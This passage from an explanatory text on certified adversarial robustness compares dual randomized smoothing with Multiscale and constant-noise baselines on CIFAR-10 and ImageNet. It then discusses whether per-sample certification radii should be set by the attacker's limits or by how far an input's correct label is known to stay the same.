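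To train the first classifier, Sun and colleagues estimate the certified radius for each image at every available noise level. They turn these radii into soft labels, so training penalizes the classifier only slightly for choosing a level that gives nearly the best radius. They also train the classifier to choose the same level when noise is added to the image, because an unstable choice would limit the final radius.

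The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. Multiscale, an earlier method, uses the largest noise level that can certify the image. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for their own method. Multiscale uses a fine-tuned denoiser, but the constant-noise models are not fine-tuned.

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
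| Constant, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Constant, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at every nonzero radius here. Constant noise at σ = 0.5 beats both methods at radii up to 1.25, except at zero, where Multiscale is more accurate. Dual smoothing has the clearest advantage when one model has to certify some images to large radii and still do reasonably well at small ones. If only one radius matters, a well-chosen constant noise level is simpler and may be better.

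The pattern on ImageNet is similar. At a radius of 1.0, dual smoothing certifies 48.0%, compared with 41.0% for Multiscale and 52.4% for constant noise at σ = 0.5. At 2.0, dual smoothing certifies 17.0% and Multiscale certifies 25.2%, while constant noise at σ = 0.5 certifies nothing. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing takes 22.6 seconds to certify an image, about 60% longer than constant noise.

Researchers still need to check how a method chooses its noise before relying on its certificates. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that guarantees may be unsound if the noise depends on the attacker's perturbation as well as the original input.

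### What limits the attacker

Certified radii and per-sample training radii both depend on the defender's model or data, but an attacker is not bound by either. Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign is limited by the size of the sticker and by what drivers would notice. If the training set contains few photographs of signs in snow, a rule based on density may give those photographs small radii. The attacker can still use the whole sticker, and can choose to attack when it snows. On this view, the radius should describe what an attacker can do, and a defence that uses smaller radii where training data is sparse is weakest on those inputs.

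Chowdhury and Urner argue that whether a changed prediction is justified depends on the process that generates the data, so the attacker's limit does not determine the correct label. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that predicts 5 is right, even if an attacker made the change.

This argument is good near another class but much weaker where the data are merely sparse. People could still read Zhang and colleagues' grey digits, so the correct labels were known even though the training data did not cover such images. Copying the label of the nearest part of the data distribution, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do, is a sensible default, but an attacker could create an input for which that label is wrong.

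For testing, each sample's radius can be the smaller of two distances, how far the attacker can move the input and how far the correct label is known to stay the same. If the attacker's limit is 8/255, an image whose label is known to stay the same up to 5/255 is tested at 5/255, and one whose label is known to stay the same up to 14/255 is tested at 8/255. Per-sample limits can then only reduce the test radius. Sampling density should not reduce it further when people can still identify the altered image, because that would hide real errors.

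For the first image, an attacker can still reach inputs with no clear label at perturbations between 5/255 and 8/255. Neither class is a safe answer for these inputs, so a security system might do better to reject them or ask a person to check them.

The attacker's limit is a better starting point for malware detection, spam filtering and face recognition at a secure entrance, because someone is actively looking for weak points and the defender can often estimate what that person can change. Per-sample radii are more useful for tables of measurements, such as the iris data, where people cannot easily check an altered row by eye. If the main concern is faulty instruments, the size of their usual errors should also limit the radius.

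RobustBench lists several uses of robust models outside security, including interpretability and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another. These uses involve no attacker, so researchers can choose whichever training radii give the best results on the task.
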